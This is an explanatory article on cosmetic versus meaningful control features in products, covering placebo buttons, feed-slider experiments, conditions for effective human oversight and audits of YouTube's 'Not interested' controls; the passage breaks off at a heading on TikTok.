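# Cosmetic and meaningful human control features in AI products

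## What makes a control feature real

A control feature is any part of a product that a person can use to direct, correct, limit or stop what the product does. Examples in AI products include sliders that adjust a feed, prompts that wait for approval, stop commands and off switches. Some of these features change what the system does, while others change little and mainly give the user, the company that bought the product or a regulator the impression that a person is in charge. The two kinds can look exactly alike, as was true of crosswalk buttons in New York long before AI.

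In 2004, pressing the walk button at Hicks and Summit Streets in Brooklyn brought a walk signal that otherwise came only when a car tripped a sensor. A similar button on Atlantic Avenue did nothing, because the lights there followed a computer's schedule. Luo (2004), in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*, reported that more than 2,500 of the city's 3,250 remaining walk buttons did not work and that buttons at 750 locations did. Ingram, in *We are all surrounded by "placebo buttons"*, quotes a later count from CNN in which about 100 in 1,000 worked. Nobody could tell by looking which buttons worked, and years of pressing them might not have helped much, since the light always changed eventually.

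As with those buttons, the question for a slider or a stop command in an AI product is whether its intended users are more likely to get what they want when they use it, and how much more likely.

An override is a control feature that replaces or cancels what the system would otherwise do. A meaningful control lets its intended users reliably produce the effect they are led to expect, in time and with an understanding of what they are doing. A cosmetic control gives users a feeling of control but, as people actually use it, has little or none of the expected effect. The extreme case is a placebo control, which looks functional but has no connection to the outcome it is supposed to change, as was the case with the button on Atlantic Avenue.

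Whether a control feature is real depends on what users have been promised. By the end of 2024, New York had accessible pedestrian signals at 3,247 intersections, according to NYC DOT's *Accessible Pedestrian Signals Program Status Report* (2025). These use tones, speech and vibrating surfaces to tell blind pedestrians when the walk phase has begun. A unit that never makes the light change sooner has not failed, because it is meant to inform pedestrians.

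### Feeling, activity and outcome

A person can feel in control, use the controls a lot, or change the outcome, and none of these guarantees the others. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* that the three did not always occur together, even within one study. The researchers, all at Microsoft, built a "Plan Mode" for an AI agent that works in Excel. In this mode, the agent asks clarifying questions, drafts a plan of at most seven steps and waits for the user, who can rewrite, reorder or delete steps, or run only the first few. With the mode off, the agent starts work immediately. Twenty-four people each did one task with the mode on and one with it off, such as building a household budget or picking a film from a large dataset.

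Fourteen of the 24 participants praised the ability to edit or rearrange the plan as a way to steer the agent, but only two edited it directly. Even counting requests typed into the chat, only ten changed the first plan. Participants did answer 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and they spent longer on the task with the mode than without it (10.4 minutes on average, against 8.8). The finished workbooks were much the same either way.

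The study didn't measure what edits did, so the plan editor may well have worked as it should even though people rarely used it. But the effect of using a control differs from the effect of having it, and even a control that works perfectly will change very little if almost nobody uses it. Kumar and colleagues think the unused features are still worth having because they make people happier with the collaboration. Plan Mode also cut the number of turns people spent on later corrections from 2.2 to 1.4. This seems a fair defence of the mode as a way of working, but a weaker one of the editor as a control. The sample was also small, and the tutorial walked people through Plan Mode's buttons but not the other mode's, which may explain some of the enthusiasm.

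Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure perceived control, which is how much control people believe they have. It can change even when the system's output doesn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes earlier work on a tool that recommends academic citations, in which users who could adjust the tool's weights judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. By contrast, people who could only correct a system's mistakes tended to underrate its accuracy and trust it less. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) notes that even controls that change nothing can raise perceived control. User satisfaction or dissatisfaction is therefore weak evidence of whether a control works.

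### The effect of a control

Better evidence comes from comparing what happens with the control and without it:

ΔP = P(outcome given use) − P(outcome given no use)

The effect of a control is the probability of the desired outcome when someone uses the control, minus the probability of that outcome when no one does. Psychologists use the same quantity to study how people judge cause and effect.

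In a hypothetical lift with a "close door" button, the doors close within three seconds 90% of the time when a rider presses it and 88% of the time when nobody does. Then ΔP = 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, or two percentage points. A rider who always presses the button sees the doors close promptly nine times out of ten and reasonably concludes that it works. But in a hundred presses, the button makes the difference only about twice. The other 88 prompt closings would have happened anyway, and the rider can't know this, having never waited without pressing.

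Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review two decades of their experiments on this mistake in *Illusions of causality*. In a typical one, people see the records of fictitious patients, only some of whom took a drug, and then rate the drug. If 80% recover with it and 80% recover without it, ΔP is zero and the drug does nothing, but people often rate it as effective. The illusion grows when the good outcome is common and when people act often, because both make the action and the outcome coincide more often. Both conditions hold for a lift button. People seem to err mostly when there is no relationship to find. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* notes that they are quite good at detecting relationships that do exist. A simple remedy is to act less often. Participants who learned to act on only about half of the trials, and so saw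 what happened when they didn't act, correctly judged that the action had no effect.

The formula requires a fair comparison. If riders press the button mostly when the doors have already been open for a while, some of the extra prompt closings are due to the wait rather than the button. Pressing the button at random would remove this bias.

An average can hide large differences between cases, and real lifts are an example. Industry insiders consulted for ABC7 News' *Does the elevator "close door" button really work?* (2018) said the "open door" button always works in a lift that is running properly. Karen Penafiel, the head of the American lift industry's trade association, told the station that people wrongly think the "close door" button is "merely a placebo". US accessibility rules require the doors to stay open long enough for people with limited mobility to get in (the U.S. Access Board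 puts the minimum at three seconds fully open), and Penafiel said the button works after that. Two years earlier, in The New York Times' *Pushing That Crosswalk Button May Make You Feel Better, but …* (2016), she had said that riders could not make the doors close any faster. The two statements are hard to reconcile completely, though both would be true of a rider who presses the button straight away.

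Suppose the later account is right, and one press in ten comes late enough to raise the chance of a prompt close by twenty points, while the other nine have no effect. The average effect is again two points, but a rider who knows when to press now has real control, even though pressing on the way in does nothing. Control also depends on who is pressing. The New York Times reported that firefighters and maintenance workers with the right keys or codes can operate the button, so the same button may be meaningful for them and cosmetic for everyone else.

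### What the person at the control needs

A low ΔP doesn't show what went wrong, but four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) give a way to sort the failures. According to the paper, a person who oversees a high-risk AI system must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective at reducing its risks. The same conditions apply to an ordinary user if "reducing the risk" is replaced with "getting what the control promises".

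Causal power means that the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. An office worker with a dummy thermostat lacks it, because adjusting the thermostat doesn't change the room's temperature, however attentive and well-meaning the worker is. According to The New York Times, a heating and cooling trade paper asked its readers in 2003 whether they had ever installed a dummy thermostat, and 51 of the 70 who replied said yes. This was an informal online survey, so it doesn't show how common dummy thermostats are.

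Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option" because the person seems able to influence the system but cannot make a relevant difference. Their examples are a malfunctioning stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default, so a pseudo-option can exist even when the hardware works. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. For example, halting a whole production line for fun is a terrible idea, but the button that does it is still a real option. An unpleasant or expensive control may achieve little because people leave it unused, but it would still affect the system if someone used it.

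Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation they are deciding in. In 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it. The box worked as designed, but *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) recounts that many users accidentally exposed private chats to Google, and OpenAI removed the option. In a statement printed by Search Engine Land, the company conceded that the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". If anything, the box had too much causal power, because ticking it had a large effect that these users had not chosen. Similarly, many users of Meta's AI app did not realise that its share button published their chats to a public feed (Fortune, 2025).

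Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's attention would wander. TikTok's 60-minute daily limit for users under 18 may be a consumer example. When the hour is up, a teenager can keep watching by entering a passcode, which the company calls an "active decision" (Fortune, 2023). (For children under 13, a parent has to set or enter the code.) The limit therefore depends on the teenager's resolve while they are using the app. In TikTok's own tests, the tool cut use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). The example is imperfect because we can't tell from those figures whether the teenagers were unable to stop or didn't want to.

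A person has fitting intentions when they want what the role requires. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who uses an AI hiring tool and must watch it for unfairness. The manager has another duty, to invite only the best candidates, which conflicts with correcting an unfair shortlist if the only way to do so is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. Sterz and colleagues also describe a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The override works and the supervisor is well informed and alert, but using it makes the outcome worse.

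On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so someone whose stop button doesn't work is not responsible for failing to stop the machine, though they may well be blamed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the most serious danger of badly designed oversight is giving people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

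### Gates and switches

Controls also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person whose contribution is necessary for the system's output from a person who can only correct an output that would come anyway. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. With an approval gate, the system cannot act until a person agrees. With a veto switch, the system acts by default and a person can step in to stop or change it, so every action goes through if that person falls asleep.

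On an older and influential scale of automation, the computer acts at level five if the human approves, while at level six the human has a limited time to object. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between these levels. One product can contain both arrangements. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (a gate) but picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch). In an emergency it brakes too fast for anybody to intervene, but a driver who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand still has a kind of corrective control. Many settings and sliders in AI products similarly shape later decisions but don't affect the one already under way.

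A gate is not necessarily the stronger safeguard. Someone who clicks "approve" on every request is necessary for every output but has no influence over which outputs get through. Any figure for ΔP is therefore only as good as the choice of outcome in the formula. The click has a total effect if the outcome is "the system acts", but none if it is "a bad action gets blocked".

The reverse case is a person who watches, sees nothing wrong and leaves the system alone. This makes no causal difference to that particular output, but Baum and Laux still count it as a large part of effective oversight, because the person *would have* stopped a defective one. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 outputs are faulty. An attentive supervisor stops nine of the ten and leaves the 990 sound outputs alone, while an inattentive one stops none. Their records would be identical in a week without faults, but the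 attentive supervisor raises the chance that a faulty output is stopped from zero to 90%. This is why Baum and Laux require a genuine overseer to be prepared and able to intervene, and set no quota of interventions.

### Cosmetic without deceit, and by degrees

None of these definitions mentions deceit. The dummy thermostats were deliberate, and one installer boasted to the trade paper that they had cut service calls by over 75%. Most of New York's walk buttons also stopped working, though nobody set out to fool pedestrians. When side streets were quiet, the main road kept its green light until a pedestrian pressed the button or a car arrived. Then traffic grew, cars tripped the sensors constantly, and computers took over the timing. By the late 1980s the city had disconnected most of the buttons. Removing them would have cost about $1 million, Luo reported, and officials always had a better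 use for the money. A control in any product that its maker keeps updating could lose its function in the same way.

TikTok's time limit falls somewhere in between. The prompt appeared and the passcode worked, but the company measured the tool's success by whether it was improving public trust through media coverage, according to internal documents in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." These motives matter a good deal in judging the company, but the control should be judged by the minute-and-a-half drop in daily use, even if everyone involved had meant well.

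Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and call a person effective when they are effective enough for the setting. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applications it may be enough that the person in charge can disregard the ranking and report the fault. They don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. A stop button that failed one time in ten would be a minor annoyance on a music player but dangerous on a robot that works beside people.

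## Feed sliders that did nothing

A slider that adjusts a social media feed is closer to the music player than to the robot, because if it does nothing, someone just sees a few posts they would rather have missed. These low stakes make it a good test of a common defence of cosmetic controls, that they do some good by pleasing people even if they have no other effect. An experiment in 2018 seemed to support this, but a larger one in 2025 found very little of the effect. The evidence for some of the older psychology behind the idea has weakened too.

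### Lottery tickets and green lights

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in 1975 for an expectation of personal success higher than the odds justify. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best known of her six studies. Office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a football player's picture on it. Twenty-seven people picked their own card, and the experimenter chose cards for another 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their card wanted $8.67 for it on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

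In another of the studies, some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket one at a time over several days, which was meant to get them more involved, and others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. In the more involved group 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the other group. Here the illusion led people to accept a lower chance of winning.

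These results may have other explanations. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that people who choose a card may simply like the player on it, or may dread giving it up and then watching it win, without believing it is more likely to win. The researchers ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In one, participants either chose a number from one to six or received one at random, then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. Across the first nine experiments, which also used a roulette wheel and identical-looking chocolates, choosing made no measurable difference. People did feel better off when a choice really improved their odds.

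Some of the later experiments, in which a prize was hidden in one of several boxes, did find a small effect. But Klusowski and colleagues also asked for ratings both before and after the choice. Some people had believed from the start that one box was luckier and had picked it, so choosing hadn't caused the illusion.

*the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes an earlier warning from a team that had tried four times to reproduce Langer's effect and failed each time, in 1995. Clark and Wohl are less ready to dismiss Langer's finding. Real lottery players choose family birthdays and avoid runs like 1-2-3-4-5-6, so they do hold odd beliefs about luck, and trivial guessing games may not bring these out. Still, a meaningless choice alone does not seem to be enough to make people feel in control.

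Unlike a lottery ticket, a slider lets people try it repeatedly and watch what happens. Jenkins and Ward (1965) studied this kind of situation in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*. On each of 60 trials, a choice between two responses led to one of two outcomes, and participants then judged how much the outcome depended on the response. Their judgements followed the number of successes and had little to do with ΔP, the real difference the response made.

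Alloy and Abramson later adapted the task, using a button and a green light. As with the useless drug in Matute and colleagues' experiments, people give themselves too much credit when the outcome is common. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not anyone presses, they typically feel that they have at least a moderate degree of control, according to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*. Other researchers have found the same pattern in many different tasks, as *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* notes, so this illusion rests on firmer ground than Langer's lottery. (A more famous claim from the button experiments, that depressed people judge their control more realistically, did not hold up, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*.)

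A social media feed resembles the 75% light. Platforms already pick posts that a user will probably enjoy, so good posts are common and will often appear just after someone moves a slider. Users will therefore probably give the slider some credit even if it has no effect.

People can also underestimate their control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argue that people are imprecise about how much control they have. Most experiments had given people no control, so any error had to be an overestimate. Collins (2016), in the post *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes a task in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of the screen 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control at the two low levels, underestimated it at 85% and got it right only at 100%.

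In 2023, Harvard placed Gino on leave and asked journals to retract four articles other than the 2011 paper over concerns about data tampering. Gino denies wrongdoing, according to Many Co-Authors, a project by six of Gino's collaborators. In the project's *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Moore writes that Gino handled all the data for the 2011 paper, but that a direct replication of its second study largely gave the original results. If the paper's finding holds, people will rate bad controls too high and good ones too low, so questionnaires about perceived control will make the two look more alike than they are.

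### A slider that shuffled the feed

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied how people deal with feed settings whose effects are hard to check. Like a lift rider who always presses the button, someone who moves a slider never sees what would have happened otherwise. They built an experimental Twitter feed with a "popularity" slider and used it in two studies, one with interviews and one online. One version of the slider filtered posts by popularity, while the other randomised the feed.

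Participants were more satisfied with the feed when it came with a slider, whether or not the slider worked. The random slider, which had no connection to popularity, raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with no slider (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*).

Perhaps more worryingly, when posts didn't match the setting, participants easily found reasons to think they did. They often blamed themselves, with the random slider as well as the working one. People who think they have misused a control have no reason to report it, so a company that relies on complaints may take a long time to discover that a setting doesn't work.

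Vaccaro and colleagues also looked at how people steered their feeds outside the experiment. Using the platforms' own controls had little effect on satisfaction, and people often improvised, for example by scrolling quickly to get to what they wanted. It seems odd that a fake slider pleased people in an experiment when the real settings on their own feeds had so little effect.

### Four explanations and a larger test

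Hsu and colleagues, who included Vaccaro, proposed four mechanisms that might explain why a random slider made people happier with a feed:

- **Expectations:** People expect a popularity slider to improve the feed, and this colours what they see after using it.
- **Clicking:** People have learned to associate clicking with good results, so any click that changes something pleases them a little.
- **Sovereignty:** People like having the option of control, even if they never use it.
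- **Randomness:** A shuffled feed really is better than one in order of time, because it contains more varied and surprising posts.

If the last explanation were right, the random slider would be misleading but useful, because it would improve the feed for a reason its label doesn't mention.

To separate the four, the researchers ran an experiment on a probability sample of US adults, drawn at random from a national list of households rather than from volunteers. After removing careless responses and people who had seen an older version of the slider, they had 762 participants across five conditions.

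| Condition | Participants | Used the control |
|---|---|---|
| No control, posts in order of time | 66 | – |
| No control, posts in random order | 66 | – |
| Working popularity slider | 254 | 80 (32%) |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | 150 | 43 (29%) |

Each person spent 60 seconds browsing a Twitter feed built from topics they had picked, such as sports or cute photos. Both sliders had seven positions and stayed off until someone activated them. The working slider sorted threads by number of likes and showed one-seventh of them at each position. The placebo slider shuffled the threads first, so each position showed a random seventh. Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were with the feed and how much control they had felt.

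Satisfaction was almost the same in all five conditions. The largest difference, between the working slider and the random feed with no slider, was 0.13 points when converted to a seven-point scale, with a 96% probability that the true gain was below 0.45. The estimated gain from a placebo slider over no slider was therefore at most 0.13 points, compared with about one point in 2018.

The swap button tested the clicking mechanism by giving people something to click that barely changed the feed. It didn't noticeably raise satisfaction. Neither did the random feed without a slider, which counts against the randomness mechanism. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no happier either, though they should have been if the sovereignty mechanism were right.

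The remaining possible explanation was expectations. People who used a slider, working or fake, felt slightly more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues counted people as feeling in control if they scored at least six out of eight on two questions. For users of the placebo slider, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. But only 28% of the people with a placebo slider touched it, so the four-point rise among users averages out to about one percentage point across everyone who had it (0.28 × 4 ≈ 1.1). This explains much of why simply adding the slider achieved so little.

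The evidence for the expectations mechanism is mostly indirect. The researchers randomly assigned who got a slider, but participants chose whether to use it, and people who use a slider may differ from people who don't. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, including how much control people generally believe they have over events in their lives. They chose not to measure expectations, because asking people what they expect can change their expectations. Expectations remain the best of the four explanations, but the researchers did not manipulate them to test their effect.

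### What the smaller effect means

The difference from 2018 may have been due to the sample. Many people in the larger study didn't use Twitter, and most of them ignored the slider. Hsu and colleagues therefore ran follow-ups with people who used Twitter at least once a month and who browsed their own feeds. Including the few people in the main study who had done the same, there were 123 participants. Some tried several versions in turn, as in the original study. Others got a vaguer slider that was always on and labeled only "Popularity".

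This time, 63% of the people with a working or placebo slider used it, about twice as many as before. But average satisfaction was still the same with the working slider as with no slider, and any increase was likely to be at most 0.43 points. Low use therefore can't fully explain the small effect. The follow-ups also complicated the findings on sovereignty, because people who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than people with no slider, yet were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people interpreted the question differently. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, rather than that they had changed it, as those who used it did.

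Hsu and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they couldn't test. In the 2018 study, the feed showed ten posts at a time, and people who never used a control saw only those ten. Moving the slider brought up new posts, even if they were chosen at random. In the 2025 study, everyone could see more posts by scrolling. If this explanation is right, the 2018 slider was a placebo as a control over popularity, but it raised satisfaction by letting people see more posts.

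The claim that fake controls please people is now much weaker, at least for feed sliders. People who use a fake slider may benefit slightly, but a company that adds one should expect almost no increase in its users' average happiness. But the experiment lasted only a minute and the slider gave instant feedback, so it provides little evidence about settings that people keep for months, or about buttons that are supposed to reduce some kind of post at an unspecified later time.

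The working slider did no better, although it showed people posts from the popularity range they chose. Anyone who judged the two sliders by user satisfaction would conclude that they were equally good.

### Real adjustments and empty offers

A control that does something small may be more persuasive than one that does nothing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) examines people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, and chose between relying on their own judgement and on an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The amount they could adjust made little difference, and people preferred the adjustable algorithm even when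 their changes were severely limited. People who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process.

These adjustments were real, so this was not a placebo study. Results improved mostly because a small amount of control persuaded people to use a better forecaster. But if people accept a system because they can change it slightly, and hardly care how much, a company can use the same method to win acceptance for a bad system with an adjustment too small to fix it.

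Three studies from 2026 look at related cases. The first, *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026), showed people posts from a fictional platform and gave half the participants the option to filter out toxic political content. Everyone rated identical posts. People who had the option were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who never got the choice. They may have judged the posts by a stricter standard because they had asked for a cleaner feed. Alqabandi and colleagues also suggest that some people gave harsh ratings to try to train the algorithm.

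The first of these results seems to conflict with Hsu and colleagues' finding that an unused slider didn't raise satisfaction with the feed, but Alqabandi and colleagues asked about satisfaction with the platform. A person could reasonably think better of a company for offering a filter without enjoying the posts any more. An explicit offer to remove toxic content is also harder to overlook, and probably more appealing, than a popularity slider near the corner of the screen.

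Promises of AI assistance can raise expectations without changing the experience. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with the same ordinary office mouse in three conditions. In one, they believed that AI was correcting and speeding up their movements. In another, they believed that it was also reading signals from their body through a sensor. No AI was involved, but the researchers made the deception convincing with pop-up windows, a staged setup error and a settings menu.

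The task relied on Fitts' law, a standard way to measure pointing. A target's difficulty in bits is log₂(2D/W), where D is its distance and W its width, and dividing this by the time taken gives a measure of speed called throughput. For example, a target that is 8 cm away and 1 cm wide has a difficulty of log₂(16) = 4 bits, and someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds achieves 5 bits per second. (The researchers also corrected for how widely each person's clicks were scattered.)

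The students expected to do much better with the supposed AI. On a seven-point scale, they rated their expected performance at 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each of the other two. Their actual throughput was practically the same, at 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second, and their ratings of workload and usability didn't differ reliably. In interviews, though, many described the supposedly AI-assisted mouse as smoother or faster. One student liked not having to make such large hand movements, and nobody suspected a trick even when the interviewer asked about deception. This shows how easily people can describe an improvement that didn't happen, although with 28 people, the study could have missed a small effect. It also tested a claim about assistance, not a control that people could operate.

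The third study found that people were satisfied without feeling as much in control. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users. Their average ratings on a five-point scale were 4.22 for satisfaction and 3.33 for perceived control, and the two were moderately correlated (0.32). People who were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong tended to feel somewhat more in control, while people who double-checked its answers did not. This makes some sense, since correcting a chatbot can change what it produces next and checking its answer does not. The survey measured perceived control with a single question, and most respondents were young students in technical subjects, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other users.

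### Can a placebo control be benevolent?

In 2013, the human-computer interaction researchers Adar, Tan and Teevan called the defence of fake controls "benevolent deception". Hsu and colleagues describe its central idea as deception that the user would want. The usual example is walk buttons that don't work. Smithsonian Magazine reported the argument that these buttons have a psychological effect on pedestrians, even though they don't change the traffic lights.

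The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which people with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can bring on severe anxiety. Those who believed a dial let them reduce the carbon dioxide had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious, although the dial did nothing. Other studies have found that an illusory sense of control improves well-being among people who have lost control over parts of their lives through illness, grief or old age.

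Unlike a placebo feed slider, the dial gave the patients what they wanted, which was to feel less afraid. If the outcome in the ΔP formula is "the patient panics less", the dial had a real effect, even though it didn't change the air. The same reasoning could excuse a fake power-up in a video game, where the player mainly wants to have fun. But a person who moves a popularity slider wants to see popular posts, and a placebo slider can't provide them.

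Hsu and colleagues think that placebo controls are rarely ethical on social media. People use feeds for many purposes, from keeping up with friends to reading the news, so one deception is unlikely to serve them all. Someone who uses the slider to find out what is popular will be misinformed. The researchers allow for exceptions. A platform might ignore requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, or tell a person who has been scrolling through bad news for hours that there is nothing new to see. In both cases the person might later approve. But the platform could also say openly that it limits such videos, or suggest a break, and it isn't obvious what lying would add.

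A false sense of control can also keep people doing something that no longer serves them. Early slot machines gained a "stopper" button that let players brake the spinning reels. The machine had already determined the result when the reels started, so the button couldn't change it, yet many gamblers felt they had caused their wins. In the experiments reported in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people who came to believe they controlled a light bulb persisted longer in a later task as its rewards shrank. Someone who believes in a fake feed slider might keep adjusting it when they would be better off unfollowing accounts or closing the app. Nobody has tested this with feeds, but the self-blame that Vaccaro and colleagues found is consistent with it.

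Medicine has dealt with the problem mainly through consent. Hsu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association prohibits doctors from giving placebos without the patient's informed consent. In a 2013 survey, 76% of patients found a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% said it was never acceptable. That certainty is hard to justify for a feed slider when the best available estimate of its benefit is close to zero. Some medical placebos still work when patients know what they are taking, which avoids deception, but few people would probably use a slider if they were told it did not change their feed.

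US law may also restrict fake controls. The Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Hsu and colleagues argue that their results strengthen the case for treating users' expectations as relevant to those choices. That argument is slightly awkward because the effect they found was so small. A simpler argument is that people choose a setting because of its label, so a false label affects their choice whether or not they enjoy the result.

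Hsu and colleagues suggest that auditors ask users why they use a feature and how they think it works, and treat a mismatch with what it really does as a warning sign. To recognise a mismatch, auditors need to know what the feature does. For a feed setting, that requires comparing feeds with and without it, as outside researchers have done for the "not interested" buttons on YouTube and TikTok.

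## "Not interested" buttons on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube and TikTok both let people mark a recommended video as "Not interested". Two outside audits seem to disagree about how well these buttons work. On YouTube in 2022, the button prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations. In a TikTok audit published in 2026, accounts that used the button saw 84% fewer videos on an unwanted topic than accounts that kept watching.

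### A button with five different effects

The YouTube figure comes from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes an experiment with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Each volunteer was randomly assigned to a group that determined what the button sent to YouTube in the background. It sent a "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the volunteer's watch history, except in the control group, where it sent nothing.

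The control group's button was a placebo, like the fake feed sliders, but here it made the comparison fairer. Everyone who rejected a video pressed the same button, and the groups differed only in what signal, if any, it sent.

Most volunteers in Mozilla's *Quantitative study* never pressed the button, but 6,147 people rejected a total of 30,314 videos between December 2021 and June 2022, or about five each. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation bad if the two were too similar. For example, one volunteer rejected a video of live webcams from the war in Ukraine and was then offered one about the transport of dead Russian soldiers.

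Research assistants judged about 44,000 of these pairs. The report's online summary, Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Approximate drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 17 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 11 |
| Dislike | 12% | 4 |
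| Not interested | 11% | 4 |

The last column shows the effect of each control, ΔP. Tubefilter (2022) reported that 39% of the judged pairs were bad in the control group, 35% for "dislike" and "not interested", and 28% for "remove from watch history". For "don't recommend channel", a 43% cut from the same 39% implies a drop of about 17 percentage points.

A normal feed contains far fewer bad recommendations than the pairs the research assistants worked on, most of which a computer model had selected to cover the whole range from probably fine to probably bad. Across all pairs, the model estimated that about 2.3% of the control group's were bad, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. If "not interested" prevented 11% of those as well, rejecting a video would prevent about one similar video in every 400 recommendations (0.023 × 0.11 ≈ 0.0025).

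Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had installed the extension. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* reports that 39.3% of those who had used YouTube's controls felt that their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% gave mixed accounts. The online summary says that people think the controls change nothing, and that they are right. Both claims go too far, because about half of these people had noticed at least some change and the experiment had measured one. The sample probably leaned towards dissatisfied users, since everyone in it had chosen to install an extension called RegretsReporter.

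### What YouTube said the buttons were for

A YouTube spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told Gizmodo that the company's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, since someone who clicks "Not interested" might be tired of one video, its maker or the whole subject, and YouTube can't tell which. Mozilla's researchers acknowledge that a single click may not justify hiding a topic for good. But they argue that these controls ought to work because YouTube offers no other tools for preventing unwanted recommendations.

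The echo chamber argument doesn't apply well to "Don't recommend channel", which has a much clearer label. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Sending "Don't recommend channel" feedback cut this to about 0.1%, so it prevented most of these recommendations but not all. Some of the rest may have appeared because volunteers went back to the channel and watched something, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

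The reply also understates how well "Not interested" works. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same controls in August 2022, a month before Mozilla published its report. They simulated users with scripts that had their own YouTube accounts. Each script watched 40 videos on a single topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics. It then tried one way of getting rid of the topic, such as clicking "Not interested" on a homepage video, up to 40 times.

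Across four topics, on-topic videos fell from an average of 28.5% of the homepage to 3.5% after accounts clicked "Not interested", a drop of 88%. For accounts that only refreshed the page, the share rose from 26% to 34%. The accounts that clicked also saw fewer videos from channels on which they had never clicked the button. With enough clicks, the button nearly filtered out an entire topic, although YouTube said its controls didn't do this.

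None of the controls significantly changed the recommendations beside a video while it plays. Mozilla also found somewhat weaker effects there, and suggested that YouTube gives more weight to the video a person is already watching.

The two studies differ on which control works best. Liu and colleagues found that "Don't recommend channel" removed only 49% of the unwanted topic. The rejected channels almost never came back, but others on the same topic remained or replaced them. In Mozilla's data, for unclear reasons, "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective control even when the later video came from a different channel.

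### Cloned accounts on TikTok

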